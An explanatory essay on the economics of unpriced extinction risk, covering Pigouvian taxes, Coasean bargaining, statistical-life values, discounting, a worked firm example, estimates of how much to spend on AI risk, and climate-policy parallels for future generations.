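# Why a profitable technology can carry an unpriced risk of human extinction, and what could correct it

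## How markets handle harm to people outside the sale

An external harm, or negative externality, is a cost that the price leaves out and that falls on people other than the buyer and seller. In the textbook case, a factory owner and his customers agree on a price for the goods, and the neighbours breathe the smoke. Economists built much of their theory of such harms on local, measurable damage like this. A technology that slightly raises the chance of human extinction also does external harm, but nearly everyone who stands to lose from it takes no part in the sale, and most of them are not yet born. Only some of the economics of smoke applies to that case.

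*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) mentions a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a brake problem that could lengthen stopping distances. The market gives drivers some protection against such faults. If buyers can find out that a model is dangerous, they pay less for it or buy another, and the maker's reputation suffers, so the maker has a reason to fix the brakes even if no government requires it. A pedestrian can't put the same pressure on the maker because she isn't a customer. Brakes that protect the driver also protect her, but the driver pays only for the safety he gets himself. Askell and colleagues therefore expect firms to spend too little on preventing harm to people who are not their customers.

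### Pigou's tax

The older of the two standard remedies is a tax named after Arthur Pigou, the Cambridge economist who wrote *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). A Pigouvian tax equals the external harm that one more unit of the activity causes. If the soot from each extra ton of a factory's output does $5 of damage to the neighbours' washing, the tax is $5 a ton, and the owner keeps producing only while a ton is worth at least $5 more than it costs to make. The tax works even if he doesn't care about the neighbours. Some soot remains, and on this approach it should, because the remaining output is worth at least its production cost plus the damage from its soot.

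Someone has to know the $5 figure to set the tax correctly. *Coasean Bargaining to Address Environmental Externalities* (Libecap, 2016) points out that officials often don't know it and rely on industry and environmental groups for the information, so the tax may be too high or too low. Officials also don't bear the cost of their own mistakes. A court can do a similar job after the harm occurs by making the factory owner pay for the damage, but only up to the value of his assets (a firm that owes more than it has is "judgment-proof").

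### Coase's bargain

The British economist Ronald Coase thought this approach started from the wrong question. Banning smoke protects the neighbours but harms the factory owner, so he thought the question should be which harm is more serious. *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) illustrates this with a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's land. Two steers destroy three tons of crops a year and three steers destroy six, at $1 a ton, so the third steer does $3 of damage. If the law makes the rancher pay for the damage, he keeps the third steer only if it brings in more than $3 over his other costs. If the law lets the cattle roam, the farmer would pay up to $3 to be rid of the third steer, so keeping it still costs the rancher the $3 he turns down. He ends up with the same herd either way, and the law affects only how much money each man has.

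George Stigler, a Chicago economist, later named this result the "Coase theorem". In *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, Medema (2020) found dozens of versions of it, many of them inconsistent with one another. In the version he considers valid, if people are rational and transactions cost nothing, they will bargain their way to an efficient use of resources (roughly, the one that produces the most value), whoever holds the rights at the start. The theorem needs further assumptions to guarantee the same outcome under either rule, as in the herd example. One is that lack of money never limits what anyone can offer.

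Coasean bargaining means private deals of this kind, in which those who cause a harm and those who suffer it agree on payment without a tax or a rule. In practice it needs four things. Someone must hold a clear right, either to be free of the harm or to cause it, because otherwise there is nothing to sell. The parties must be able to identify each other. Negotiating must cost less than the deal is worth. Each side must be able to check and enforce what the other has promised. The farmer and the rancher meet these conditions because they know whose land is whose, each has one neighbour to talk to, and trampled crops are hard to hide.

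Such deals work best for land, because it stays in place and has boundaries. Libecap gives the example of conservation easements, in which a landowner accepts limits on the use of his land in return for something such as lower taxes. For air or ocean fish, defining private rights to the resource itself costs too much. The usual substitute is a cap on total use with tradable permits, which requires a government or something like one. Where nobody has defined any rights, trade fails because there are no recognised parties.

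A large number of parties may not, by itself, hinder bargaining as much as one would expect. Medema describes laboratory experiments by Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer in which people bargained with full knowledge of one another's payoffs. About 95 percent of the bargains were efficient, and groups of more than three dozen did not do noticeably worse than small ones. But the experimenters had already found the parties, brought them together and told them the stakes, and those steps would be most of the work of bargaining over a city's smoke.

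In his 1960 article, Coase called costless transactions "a very unrealistic assumption" and did not claim that real polluters and their victims would generally settle matters this way. A deal, he wrote, involves finding out whom to deal with, telling them the terms, negotiating, drawing up a contract and checking that the other side keeps to it. He named direct government regulation as one alternative for smoke that affects a vast number of people. According to Medema, the bargaining result fills only 14 of the article's 44 pages, and Coase meant it as a useful fiction to show that Pigou's taxes would also be unnecessary in the frictionless world of textbook theory. Coase cared more about showing that markets, firms and governments all cost something to run and work imperfectly, so one has to compare them case by case, with doing nothing among the options.

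Coase said much the same three decades later in his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production* (1991). He called the Coase theorem a "stepping stone" towards studying economies where transactions have costs, and accepted that government action might do better than private negotiation in such economies. Medema treats the theorem only as a benchmark, since no policy situation meets its assumptions.

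An old criticism of the theorem, that it ignores future generations, bears directly on extinction. Medema reports the defenders' answer that if transactions truly cost nothing, bargaining takes no time, so everyone with a stake, whenever they live, has already settled. This answer is strange but logically sound, and it shows how much one has to assume before unborn people can be party to a bargain. People who do not yet exist cannot be found, negotiate, sign a contract, or go to court over a broken promise, so all four practical conditions fail unless someone alive acts for them.

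### Putting a figure on a small chance of death

A tax or a court award requires a figure for the harm, but with most dangerous products the harm is only a possibility. The usual first step is to calculate the expected harm, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a fire that does $1 million of damage is an expected harm of $1,000.

For deaths, economists use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay to avoid a small risk of death, divided by that risk. If 100,000 people each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they spend $10 million in total and prevent one death on average. The value of a statistical life is then $10 million, which is about the figure used in US policy. The name is misleading, because these people have paid to reduce a small risk and have not put a price on anyone's life, including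 their own.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each car with faulty brakes has a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of killing a pedestrian, and that we value the harm of a death at $10 million. The expected harm is then $1,000 per car per year. The Pigouvian tax equals that amount, or $8 million a year for 8,000 cars. If the maker could repair the brakes for $300 a car, the repair would be much cheaper than the tax.

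Insurers' methods for estimating risk and the value of a statistical life are both hard to apply to extinction. Insurers can estimate the probability of a fire from records of past fires, but there is no record of past human extinctions to use in the same way. Economists derive the value of a statistical life from people's choices about small risks to themselves. Those choices are little evidence of what the same people would give to keep humanity going, and none of what people not yet born would give.

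Analysts also adjust for delay with a discount rate, the yearly rate at which a later benefit or harm counts for less than one today. At 3 percent, they divide by 1.03 for every year of delay. Over 200 years the divisor is 1.03²⁰⁰, or about 369, so a harm 200 years away counts for about 0.3 percent of its size. A disaster that would cost $1 trillion then counts as about $2.7 billion today, and a death valued at $10 million counts as about $27,000. The result depends heavily on the rate chosen. At 1 percent, the same harm counts for nearly 14 percent of its size.

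It makes sense to discount future money because a sum invested today grows, and because people in the future will probably be richer and miss a given dollar less. But many philosophers think a death should not count for less merely because it comes later. An analyst who converts deaths into dollars and then discounts the dollars is counting later deaths for less, perhaps without noticing, unless he also raises the dollar value of a life as incomes grow.

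### Customers, bystanders and future people

Customers who know a product's danger can ask for a lower price or refuse to buy it. Bystanders are people alive now who do not buy the product but bear part of its risk, like the pedestrian. They have no say in the sale, though they can sue or vote. Future people are everyone who would live later if humanity survives, and they cannot sue or vote.

This last group, future people, includes those who will be born and may be harmed, and those who may never be born. A girl born in 2040 who dies in a catastrophe in 2060 will be a victim in the ordinary sense, because she will lose most of her life. If the catastrophe causes human extinction, the grandchildren she would have had will never exist. A leaking waste store that poisons a village in 2150 mainly harms people who, like her, are alive when it happens, whereas extinction also prevents all later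 human lives.

Philosophers disagree about whether that second effect is a loss, and to whom. *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad, 2023) begins with a case from the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit that illustrates the disagreement. Parfit compared a war that kills 99 percent of humanity with one that kills everyone. Anyone who counts only deaths will find the second war slightly worse. Parfit thought it many times worse, largely because it would also prevent all later lives.

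Total views count the lives that extinction would prevent. They value an outcome by adding up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives in it, so a good life that never begins lowers the sum just as a good life cut short does. Strict person-affecting views hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for a particular person, so never being born harms no one. Both views count the death of a girl killed by an extinction in 2060. Both can also count what the living lose beyond their own lives, such as work they had hoped others would carry on.

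Even on a total view, the size of the loss depends on how long humanity would otherwise have lasted. Thorstad works through a simple model from the philosopher Toby Ord in which every century of human life has the same value *v* and the same extinction risk *r*. Humanity survives the first *i* centuries with probability (1 − *r*)^*i*, so the risk reduces the expected value of later centuries just as a discount rate would. Adding up *v*(1 − *r*)^*i* over all centuries gives *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. The whole expected future is therefore worth only four centuries like this one if the risk is 20 percent per century, and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1 percent.

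In the same model, one extra percentage point of risk in this century reduces expected value by 0.01 × *v*/*r*. That is five years' worth of human life in the high-risk world and ten centuries' worth in the low-risk one, so an added risk destroys less when the future already looks dangerous. The loss is larger if later centuries are more populous or better to live in. It is also larger if the danger is high now but will soon fall to a very low level, though Thorstad finds the support for that hypothesis weak.

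On a strict person-affecting view, extinction harms the people it kills but not those who would otherwise have been born later. If it happened today, it would kill about eight billion people, and for most products, most of those people would have bought nothing from the firm that caused it.

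## A worked example: one firm, its customers, bystanders and future people

The argument that a product can make money while carrying an unpriced risk of human extinction has five premises.

1. A firm sells a product if its owners expect to gain from the sale. A customer buys it if it is worth more to her than the price plus any harm she expects to suffer from buying it.
2. Some products slightly raise the chance of human extinction.
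3. Nearly all the expected harm from such a product falls on bystanders and future people.
4. Bystanders are too numerous and scattered to strike a deal with the firm, and future people can't bargain at all.
5. No tax, rule or court makes the firm pay for the expected harm, and owners and customers don't care enough about other people to act as if they had to pay.

Such a product can therefore sell well even when its expected harm is many times larger than the combined gain to the firm and its customers. The fifth premise is the easiest to dispute, because people sometimes refuse to buy things on principle, and governments tax and regulate dangerous products.

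Several people have made parts of this argument. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill wrote that future people "can't bargain or trade with us, so they have little representation in the market" (quoted in The Conversation's review of the book). He was making a moral case for the living to take future people into account voluntarily, which he saw as an extension of the movements for civil rights and women's suffrage.

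In *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (AI Impacts, 2022), Katja Grace argued that people would have reason to deploy dangerous AI systems even if they knew about the danger. In one of her two examples, a person can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human lawyer for $10,000. He believes that the spread of such systems is gradually taking control away from humanity, and this bothers him, but his own case would add very little to the problem, so he won't pay an extra $9,900 to avoid contributing to it. In the other, a developer must decide whether to deploy the largest AI model so far. He thinks there is a 1 percent chance that it is large enough to threaten humanity, but calling off the project would badly damage his career. If that damage came to a tenth of what his career is worth to him, he would call off the project only if he valued humanity's future at more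 than ten careers. Grace supposes that he values it highly, but at less than that, so he would deploy the model.

In a May 2026 lecture, *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), Andrew Leigh, an economist and assistant minister in the Australian government, described a missing market for survival. People not yet born can't insure themselves against extinction, sue over the risk or pay us to avoid it, so they have no way to show what survival is worth to them. Among the living, survival is a public good, meaning that everyone benefits no matter who pays for it, so everyone has a reason to let someone else pay. Firms can profit from making a technology more powerful, but much of the benefit of making it safer goes to rivals and later generations. Leigh concluded that an extra dollar spent on reducing the risk is worth more to society than to whoever spends it, so people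 spend too little.

The same reasoning applies to lesser harms. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies may have too little incentive to reduce harms to third parties, such as the distress of people who appear in AI-generated sexual images without their consent.

### Why the firm sells and its customers buy

Suppose a firm has 100 million customers. Each sale brings the firm $30 of profit and leaves the customer $20 better off, so the total gain is $5 billion. The product also carries a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, soon enough to kill everyone now alive. If each life is valued at $10 million, the deaths of 8.2 billion people would be a loss of $82 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of that loss is an expected harm of $82 billion. This comes to $820 for each sale, against a gain of $50, so a Pigouvian tax equal to the harm would end the business.

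If a million people own the firm in equal shares, the gains and harms divide as follows.

| Group | People | Gain | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | 1 million | $3 billion | $10 million |
| Customers | 100 million | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| Bystanders | about 8.1 billion | nothing | about $81 billion |

The $10 million figure comes from US policy, and people in poorer countries would pay much less to avoid the same risk. Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, put the average at $6.4 million in high-income countries, $1.2 million and $420,000 in the two middle groups, and $107,000 in low-income countries. With roughly 1.4, 2.9, 3.2 and 0.7 billion people in those groups, the average life comes out at about $1.7 million and the expected harm at about $14 billion. The product still does nearly three times as much harm as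 good. (Many people would object to valuing a poor person's life at a sixtieth of a rich person's, which is one reason to use a single figure for everyone.)

The owners would die too, but avoiding a one-in-a-million chance of death is worth only $10 to each of them, and each makes $3,000. A sole owner would make $3 billion for taking the same risk. The risk to their own lives would give the owners a reason to stop only if more than 300 million people shared the profit equally, because each share would then be less than $10. If everyone on Earth owned an equal share, each would get 37 cents, and everyone except the customers would vote to close the firm.

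The owners' fear of death restrains the firm more when the risk is larger. At a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction, each of the million owners would face an expected harm of $10,000 for a profit of $3,000, and would want to stop. The objection is therefore fair against stories in which executives knowingly run a large risk of killing themselves for modest sums, but it is weak when the risk is small and the profit is large.

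Customers have a similar choice. Each gains $20 and bears $10 of the expected harm, so even if they knew the risk and voted on the product together, they would vote to keep it. But they don't decide together. If every sale adds equally to the danger, one purchase adds a chance of one in 100 trillion, and the harm to the buyer herself is worth about $0.0000001. This holds for much more dangerous products too. If the product carried a one-in-a-hundred chance of extinction, a single purchase would still cost the buyer only a tenth of a cent in added risk to her own life. (If the danger comes from developing the product at all, a purchase adds to it only by adding to the firm's revenue.)

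Buyers may still refuse for other people's sake, and a little altruism would be enough. A purchase does $820 of expected harm to everyone combined. A customer who gives a stranger's life 2.5 percent of the weight she gives her own would count this as $20.50, which is more than her $20 gain. Someone with that level of concern who would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death to herself would pay $2.50 to remove it for a stranger. But to refuse on these grounds, she has to take a one-in-100-trillion chance seriously and multiply it by eight billion people, which few shoppers do. Grace also notes that people rarely send large amounts of their money to poorer people who would benefit more from it.

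There is some evidence that buyers will pay more to avoid harming others. In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015) set up a laboratory market in which the cheaper way of making a product harmed third parties and a more expensive way reduced the harm. In their first study, in Switzerland, many consumers and firms persistently preferred to avoid the harm. But a laboratory market is small enough for one person's choice to make a visible difference.

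*Understanding Markets with Socially Responsible Consumers* (Kaufmann, Andre and Kőszegi, 2024) shows that when one buyer in a large market abstains, the price falls very slightly and the other buyers take up some of what she gave up. Each buys only a tiny amount more, but there are so many of them that their combined increase is not negligible. If supply and demand respond equally strongly to price, refusing one unit lowers total sales by only half a unit. People therefore buy too much even when every one of them takes full account of the harm.

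In the worked example this would cut the harm of a purchase from $820 to $410, and a fully conscientious customer would still refuse to buy. The effect may also be weak for something like software, which a firm can supply in any quantity at the same price. Kaufmann and colleagues surveyed 2,000 US consumers about goods such as fuel, meat and clothing. They found that 54 percent thought a change in their own consumption would change total consumption by the same amount, while 38 percent expected a smaller effect. So most buyers don't excuse a purchase by saying that someone else would buy the thing anyway. If enough of them knew of the risk and believed in it, a boycott could hurt the firm, but the firm has little reason to tell them.

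### What it would cost to buy the firm out

The bystanders have far more at stake than the firm and its customers. They could pay $5 billion to keep the product off the market, which would fully compensate both. Each bystander would pay about 62 cents and get $10 worth of safety in return. Under the Coase theorem, the parties would make this deal if bargaining were frictionless.

In practice, each bystander keeps her 62 cents, because if the others raise the money she is safe without paying, and if they don't, her contribution won't save her. A truly voluntary bargain has two stages. People first decide individually whether to take part, and then only those who join negotiate. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argued that earlier writers had skipped the first stage.

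The worked example shows how such a bargain fails. Suppose all 8.1 billion bystanders have joined. Any one of them can leave without endangering the deal, so people leave and the rest pay more, until about 500 million remain, each paying about $10. If one more person left, the others would have to pay more than their safety is worth to them, and the deal would collapse. This gives each person a reason to stay, but she is already paying almost the whole $10 that the safety is worth to her, so a cent's worth of trouble is enough to put her off. Dixit and Olson found the same weakness in their own model, where the efficient outcome can occur but does not survive even very small transaction costs.

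When Hong and Lim (2016) had people play the two-stage game, free-riding made the outcome less than fully efficient, but by less than Dixit and Olson had predicted, particularly with more players. But Hong and Lim, like Hoffman and Spitzer, had already brought the players together. If finding the bystanders, explaining the risk and collecting the money cost more than $9.38 per person, the deal wouldn't be worth making even if no one tried to free-ride.

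Charging everyone an equal share would also be a problem. On Viscusi and Masterman's figures, avoiding a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth about 11 cents to a person in a low-income country and 42 cents to one in a lower-middle-income country. So nearly half the world would have good reason to refuse a 62-cent charge, and richer people would have to pay more. Paying firms not to sell dangerous products would also encourage other firms to announce dangerous products in order to be paid.

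The law could instead give each bystander the right to be free of the risk. The firm would then have to pay $81 billion for permission to earn $3 billion, so it would give up. That is the better result here, but the same rule would also stop a product worth $500 billion to its customers, since any one of 8.1 billion people could hold out for more money. Coase's rancher kept the same number of steers whoever held the rights, because he had only one neighbour to deal with. With billions of bystanders, whoever holds the right at the start will probably keep it, and that determines whether the product is sold. Dixit and Olson's solution was a form of coercion. A government could, for example, collect the money as a tax.

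### A smaller risk, and people not yet born

Now suppose the chance of extinction is one in 100 million. The expected harm to the living falls to $820 million, or $8.20 a sale, while the gain is still $50 a sale. If only the living count, the gain easily exceeds the harm, and the firm could pay a Pigouvian tax of $8.20 a sale and stay in business. Someone who holds a strict person-affecting view, on which nobody suffers by never being born, could end the analysis there.

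On a total view, we must also count the future lives that extinction would prevent. If each counts for $10 million, like a life today, the expected harm reaches $5 billion once the expected number of future lives is about 42 billion. That is less than half the roughly 100 billion people who, by Leigh's estimate, have lived so far. At the present rate of about 130 million births a year, 42 billion people will be born in a little over three centuries. The review in The Conversation gives a figure of 9.1 trillion future people if humanity lasts a million years with a population of only one billion. The expected harm is then about $910 billion, and the product fails by a huge margin.

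These are *expected* lives, so they depend on what else might end humanity first. In Toby Ord's simple model, with the same risk of extinction in every century and births at today's rate, the expected number falls below 42 billion only if that background risk is higher than about 24 percent a century. A small discount rate has much the same effect. If a life counts for 0.3 percent less with every year that passes before it begins, all future births together are worth about 43 billion lives today, and the product only just fails. At 1 percent they are worth about 13 billion, and the product passes. The result therefore depends heavily on whether future lives "count equally". Leigh points out that at 5 percent a year, one life today outweighs eight billion lives 500 years from now.

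The answer depends just as much on the probability of extinction. If we count only people alive today, the product stops being worth its risk when that probability reaches about one in 16 million. The firm might put the chance at one in 100 million and its critics might put it at one in a million, and no accident record could show which is right.

The American judge Richard Posner thought that cost-benefit analysis could still be useful for risks of this kind. In *Catastrophe* (2004), he applied it to asteroid impacts, particle accelerator accidents, climate change and bioterrorism. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, critically examined his claim to have one consistent method for all four. The risks differ greatly in how much anyone can know about them. Geologists can count the craters left by past asteroid impacts, but no particle accelerator has ever started a catastrophic chain reaction.

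Leigh thinks that such uncertainty is a reason for more caution, because nobody would be left to learn from the mistake after extinction. This argument is persuasive when someone can describe a plausible route from the product to the catastrophe. Without that condition, it would rule out almost everything, since anyone can assert that a new phone has a one-in-16-million chance of ending the world. The argument also doesn't account for products that make extinction less likely. A firm that lowered the chance by one in a million would provide $82 billion of benefit to people alive today, but it could charge its customers for very little of that. Markets would undersupply such products for the same reason that they oversupply dangerous ones.

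### A catastrophe two centuries away

Suppose the risk is still one in a million, but the catastrophe would come 200 years after the sale, when everyone alive today will be dead. The owners, customers and bystanders then bear none of the expected harm themselves, so the bystanders wouldn't pay even one cent each to buy out the firm for their own safety. Any reason they have to stop it must come from concern for others or from a financial interest in later generations, created by public debt and asset prices.

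If 8.2 billion people are alive when extinction happens, their deaths are still an expected harm of $82 billion at that time. Discounted at 3 percent a year, that is about $220 million today, or $2.20 a sale, and the product passes. At 1 percent it is about $11 billion, and the product fails. The result therefore depends on the discount rate, even without counting the generations that extinction would prevent.

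People care about their descendants, which gives them a strong reason to support a law against the product but almost no reason to stop buying it. Suppose a customer and everyone after her have two children each, with a new generation every 25 years. After 200 years she has 256 descendants in the latest generation, assuming the family lines don't cross. Suppose also that she cares about each of them as much as she cares about herself and doesn't discount future harm. The whole product then does them $2,560 of expected harm, so she should vote for a politician who promises to ban it. But her own purchase does them less than a hundredth of a cent of harm, and the product is worth $20 to her.

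Grace thinks long delays will be common with AI. In a large class of the scenarios she has in mind, the catastrophe comes decades or more after the decisions that led to it. After a few decades, unlike after 200 years, many of today's young people would still be alive, but most of the older people who run companies would not.

### How much precaution the living alone would justify

Many people who worry about AI expect the danger within a decade or two, when it would kill most people now living. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, estimated how much we should pay to reduce that danger if we put no value on future generations. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to an average American, which is more than the annual US income per person of about $85,000. Jones also considered Covid-19, which had a mortality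 rate of roughly 0.3 percent. The United States gave up about 4 percent of a year's GDP in response, through reduced economic activity. He admits that the pandemic was short and that nobody knows whether 4 percent was the right amount.

In his model, people divide their income between ordinary consumption and reducing the risk. After a period of about ten years the catastrophe either happens or it doesn't, and if it doesn't they live out their lives. They should keep spending on safety until another dollar would do them as much good if they simply consumed it. At that point

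*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *L*

where *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, *δ* is the risk of extinction, and *L* is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption. The remaining term, *η*, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones takes *L* to be about 180, since $10 million is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. With a risk of 1 percent and a cautious *η* of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 0.018, so people should spend about 1.8 percent of their income.

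His full baseline gives a much larger figure for the best level of spending, 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. He assumes that the risk is 1 percent, that money could remove at most half of it, and that spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Halving either the risk or the value of a life lowers the figure to 8.3 percent. The figure is 5.9 percent if money could remove only a fifth of the risk, and 29.5 percent if people also care about a future population as large as the present one.

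Jones isn't confident in any of these inputs, so he ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges, including a risk anywhere from zero to 2 percent. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. In 65 percent of the runs it was worth spending at least 1 percent, and in 33 percent it was worth spending nothing, because the risk was too low or spending did too little to reduce it. In an article for Stanford's business school (Gilson 2026), Jones gave 1 percent of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, as a minimum and said the right amount was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

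The weakest input is how much safety the money would buy. Nobody has measured it, and Jones's baseline value is a guess. If spending were a fifth as effective as he assumes, the best amount to spend would be zero. It would also be zero if the risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent.

At a risk of one in a million, then, the best choice in Jones's model would be to spend nothing. This is consistent with the worked example because the money buys more safety there. In Jones's baseline, spending a year of the whole country's income removes only part of the risk. In the example, society can remove all of the product's risk by giving up $5 billion of gains. A cheap and complete remedy can be worth using against a danger too small to justify an expensive and partial one.

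Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reached a stronger conclusion with a different model. In one version, a planner acting for everyone would give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid a long-run extinction risk that looks almost negligible. The share is largest when the planner is patient and AI makes the economy grow fast, because the planner then has more to lose from extinction. Jones's result is more useful for answering people who don't care about the distant future, since his baseline counts only the remaining lives of people already alive.

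All these estimates describe what people together should be willing to pay. An AI laboratory deciding alone faces a different calculation, and Jones says that the laboratories' actions have "huge externalities". If a laboratory spends $1 billion to make everyone a little safer, it bears the whole cost, but most of the benefit goes to people who own no shares in it and buy nothing from it.

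## Carbon emissions: bargaining with people not yet born

Fossil fuels are the best-studied case of a harm whose victims mostly can't negotiate because they don't exist yet. A power station sells its electricity today, but its carbon dioxide warms the planet for centuries. Economic models generally find that humanity as a whole would gain from burning less fossil fuel, though whether a particular person would gain depends a good deal on when she was born.

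### Who pays and who gains

In *Climate change and the problem of social cost* (2023), the economist William Jaeger asked whether self-interested voters would ever choose to stabilise the climate. He used three integrated assessment models, which combine models of the economy and the climate to estimate what emission cuts cost and how much damage they prevent. The costs start at once, but most of the benefits come decades later. He found that most adults, including a voter of median age, would pay more over the rest of their lives than they would get back.

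In one of the three models, RICE-2010, the best policy is a worldwide carbon tax that rises from $63 a tonne in the 2020s to $243 in the 2070s. Cooperating on this policy is worth about $500 billion to the world up to roughly 2110, which is less than 1 percent of one year's world output. Extending the count into the 2120s doubles the figure to $1 trillion, but almost no one who is an adult today will live to see those years. Countries also have an incentive to free-ride, since a group that pulled out while the rest carried on would get more than twice what it gets by cooperating. Jaeger thinks the delay in benefits is the bigger problem, because trade sanctions and side payments can keep countries in an agreement only if their voters gain something from it.

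Yang and Suh (2021), in *Economic disparity among generations under the Paris Agreement*, estimated how action to hold warming to 2°C would change people's lifetime income from 2020 onwards, by year of birth, in 169 countries. They discounted at 3 percent a year. People born before 1960 lose in nearly every country. In low-income countries, those born in 1950 lose about 3 percent on average and those born in 2020 gain about 6 percent. In high-income countries, every age group loses on average, by up to 2 percent, under the more commonly used estimate of the damage from warming. But under a much less certain estimate of the longer-term damage, people born there from about 1960 onwards gain.

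Jaeger's conclusion is therefore too sweeping for the whole world. In most of the poorer countries, more than half the people alive in 2020 were born late enough to gain. His conclusion better fits Eastern Europe, where fewer than half would gain on either estimate.

He also assumes that people vote only for their own benefit. In a US survey, *Stated Preference Estimates of the Average Social Cost of Carbon* found that people were willing to pay an average of $1,116 a year to keep warming below 2°C by 2100. Respondents didn't actually have to pay, so the true figure may be a lot lower, but their willingness is hard to explain by self-interest alone. *Intergenerational altruism and climate policy preferences* found that people who care more about future generations support climate policy more strongly.

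Government action so far looks closer to Jaeger's prediction. He cites an estimate that the average carbon price across all the world's emissions was about $2 a tonne in 2019, compared with the $40 to $60 needed according to the models. That comparison leaves out regulations and other policies, so it overstates the neglect.

### Letting later generations pay

Jaeger assumes that later generations can't pay us to cut emissions. In *Efficiency and future generations*, the Oxford philosopher John Broome argues that they can, and that nobody alive needs to make a sacrifice.

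He starts by noting that we will leave later generations roads, factories and machines, which are good for them, and an atmosphere full of greenhouse gas, which is bad for them. They would prefer somewhat fewer roads and cleaner air. We could give them that by moving investment from ordinary projects into windmills and insulation, while consuming as much in total as we do now.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that cutting emissions would cost the living $100 billion and would spare people 50 years from now $600 billion of damage. The government puts a price on carbon, so emitters cut back. It then borrows $100 billion to compensate everyone who lost by the change, for example by cutting other taxes, so nobody today is worse off. At 3 percent interest, the debt grows to about $438 billion after 50 years. Taxpayers then pay it off and still come out $162 billion ahead.

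People not yet born can't send goods back in time, so the compensation has to come from people alive today, who can be repaid later because lives overlap. A young woman today gives some goods to an old man who bears the cost of cutting emissions. When she is old, a younger person repays her and is later repaid by someone younger still, until the cost falls on the people who enjoy the better climate. Government debt already works this way. Savers buy bonds, and later taxpayers repay them.

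Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if at least one person prefers it and no one prefers things as they were, and they call a situation efficient if no such change is possible. Broome's scheme is a Pareto improvement, but it has the victims pay the polluters to stop. He agrees that this leaves an injustice in place. He thinks the best policy would ask the present generation for a real sacrifice, but decades of failure have convinced him that it won't make one, so he prefers a deal that people might accept.

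I think the weak point of the scheme is the government that runs it.

A government may borrow $100 billion for the climate and spend it on something else. Later taxpayers, who cannot refuse the loan, would then inherit both the debt and the warming. Even so, Broome's scheme undermines Jaeger's premise, because it shows how people not yet born could bear the cost.

### When a policy changes who is born

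Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm. A carbon tax changes how much people travel, whom they meet and when they have children, so most of the people alive in 2150 with the tax would never have existed without it. Philosophers call this the nonidentity effect. It complicates the idea of a Pareto improvement, which depends on asking the same people which of two situations they prefer.

We might get round this by asking only the people who would exist either way, but Broome shows that their answers can form a cycle. His example has three people and three possible worlds, with one person missing from each (the names are added here).

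| | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | mediocre life | good life | never born |
| World 2 | never born | mediocre life | good life |
| World 3 | good life | never born | mediocre life |

Only Ben lives in both World 1 and World 2, and he prefers World 1. Only Cara lives in both World 2 and World 3, and she prefers World 2. Only Ann lives in both World 3 and World 1, and she prefers World 3. Whichever world we choose, another is better by this test.

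Broome's replacement keeps the usual test for people who will exist whatever we do. At least one of them must prefer the change, and none may prefer things as they were. For everyone else, it considers only resources, and the change must leave them, as a group, a stock of goods at least as beneficial as the one they would otherwise have had. Broome calls a situation "constrained efficient" if no possible change passes both tests. By this standard, free emissions are still wasteful, and the living can reduce the waste without a sacrifice.

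The standard guarantees very little to any particular future person. If a policy raised the future population from 10 to 12 billion and left the same total resources, each person's share would fall by a sixth, and the policy could still meet the standard. Broome accepts that every future person might end up worse off than the people who would have lived instead.

### An agent for people not yet born

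Someone alive could also bargain on behalf of later generations, much as a guardian represents a child in court. In *The Value and Applicability of Bargaining in an Intergenerational Setting*, Howard (2011) tested this idea in a model with two periods and one representative person in each. The first person burns a resource, and the pollution harms the second. The first can also spend part of her output on research that makes the second more productive. Without a bargain, she burns as much as suits her and spends nothing on research.

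In the bargaining version, an agency holds the right to the resource on the later person's behalf. The earlier person makes a single offer, which specifies how much she will burn and how much research she will do in return. The agency accepts if the later person ends up at least as well off as he would be if she burned nothing. She therefore offers just enough research to make up for the pollution:

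*A* = *T* × (e^*D* − 1) / *ρ*

*A* is her spending on research, *D* is the damage from the pollution, *T* is the later person's productivity without the research, and *ρ* is how much each unit of research adds to that productivity.

Howard compared this bargain with no policy at all, with a tax on the resource that pays for research, and with a planner who maximises the weighted welfare of both people. With his baseline numbers, the equations imply that bargaining cuts the amount burned by about a third and achieves roughly four-fifths of the improvement the planner could make, while the tax achieves about 95 percent. Howard concludes that bargaining usually does slightly worse than the tax but well enough to be worth considering. Oddly, when research becomes more effective, the planner does more of it but the bargainer does less, because less research is now enough to win the agency's consent.

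The model assumes that the agency costs nothing to run, knows what later people will want and is loyal to them. Howard replies that a government needs the same knowledge and loyalty to set the right tax. That is a fair defence of bargaining as an alternative to taxes, but both would still depend on an agency that nobody has yet built. Howard also leaves out debt, the form of payment Broome relies on.

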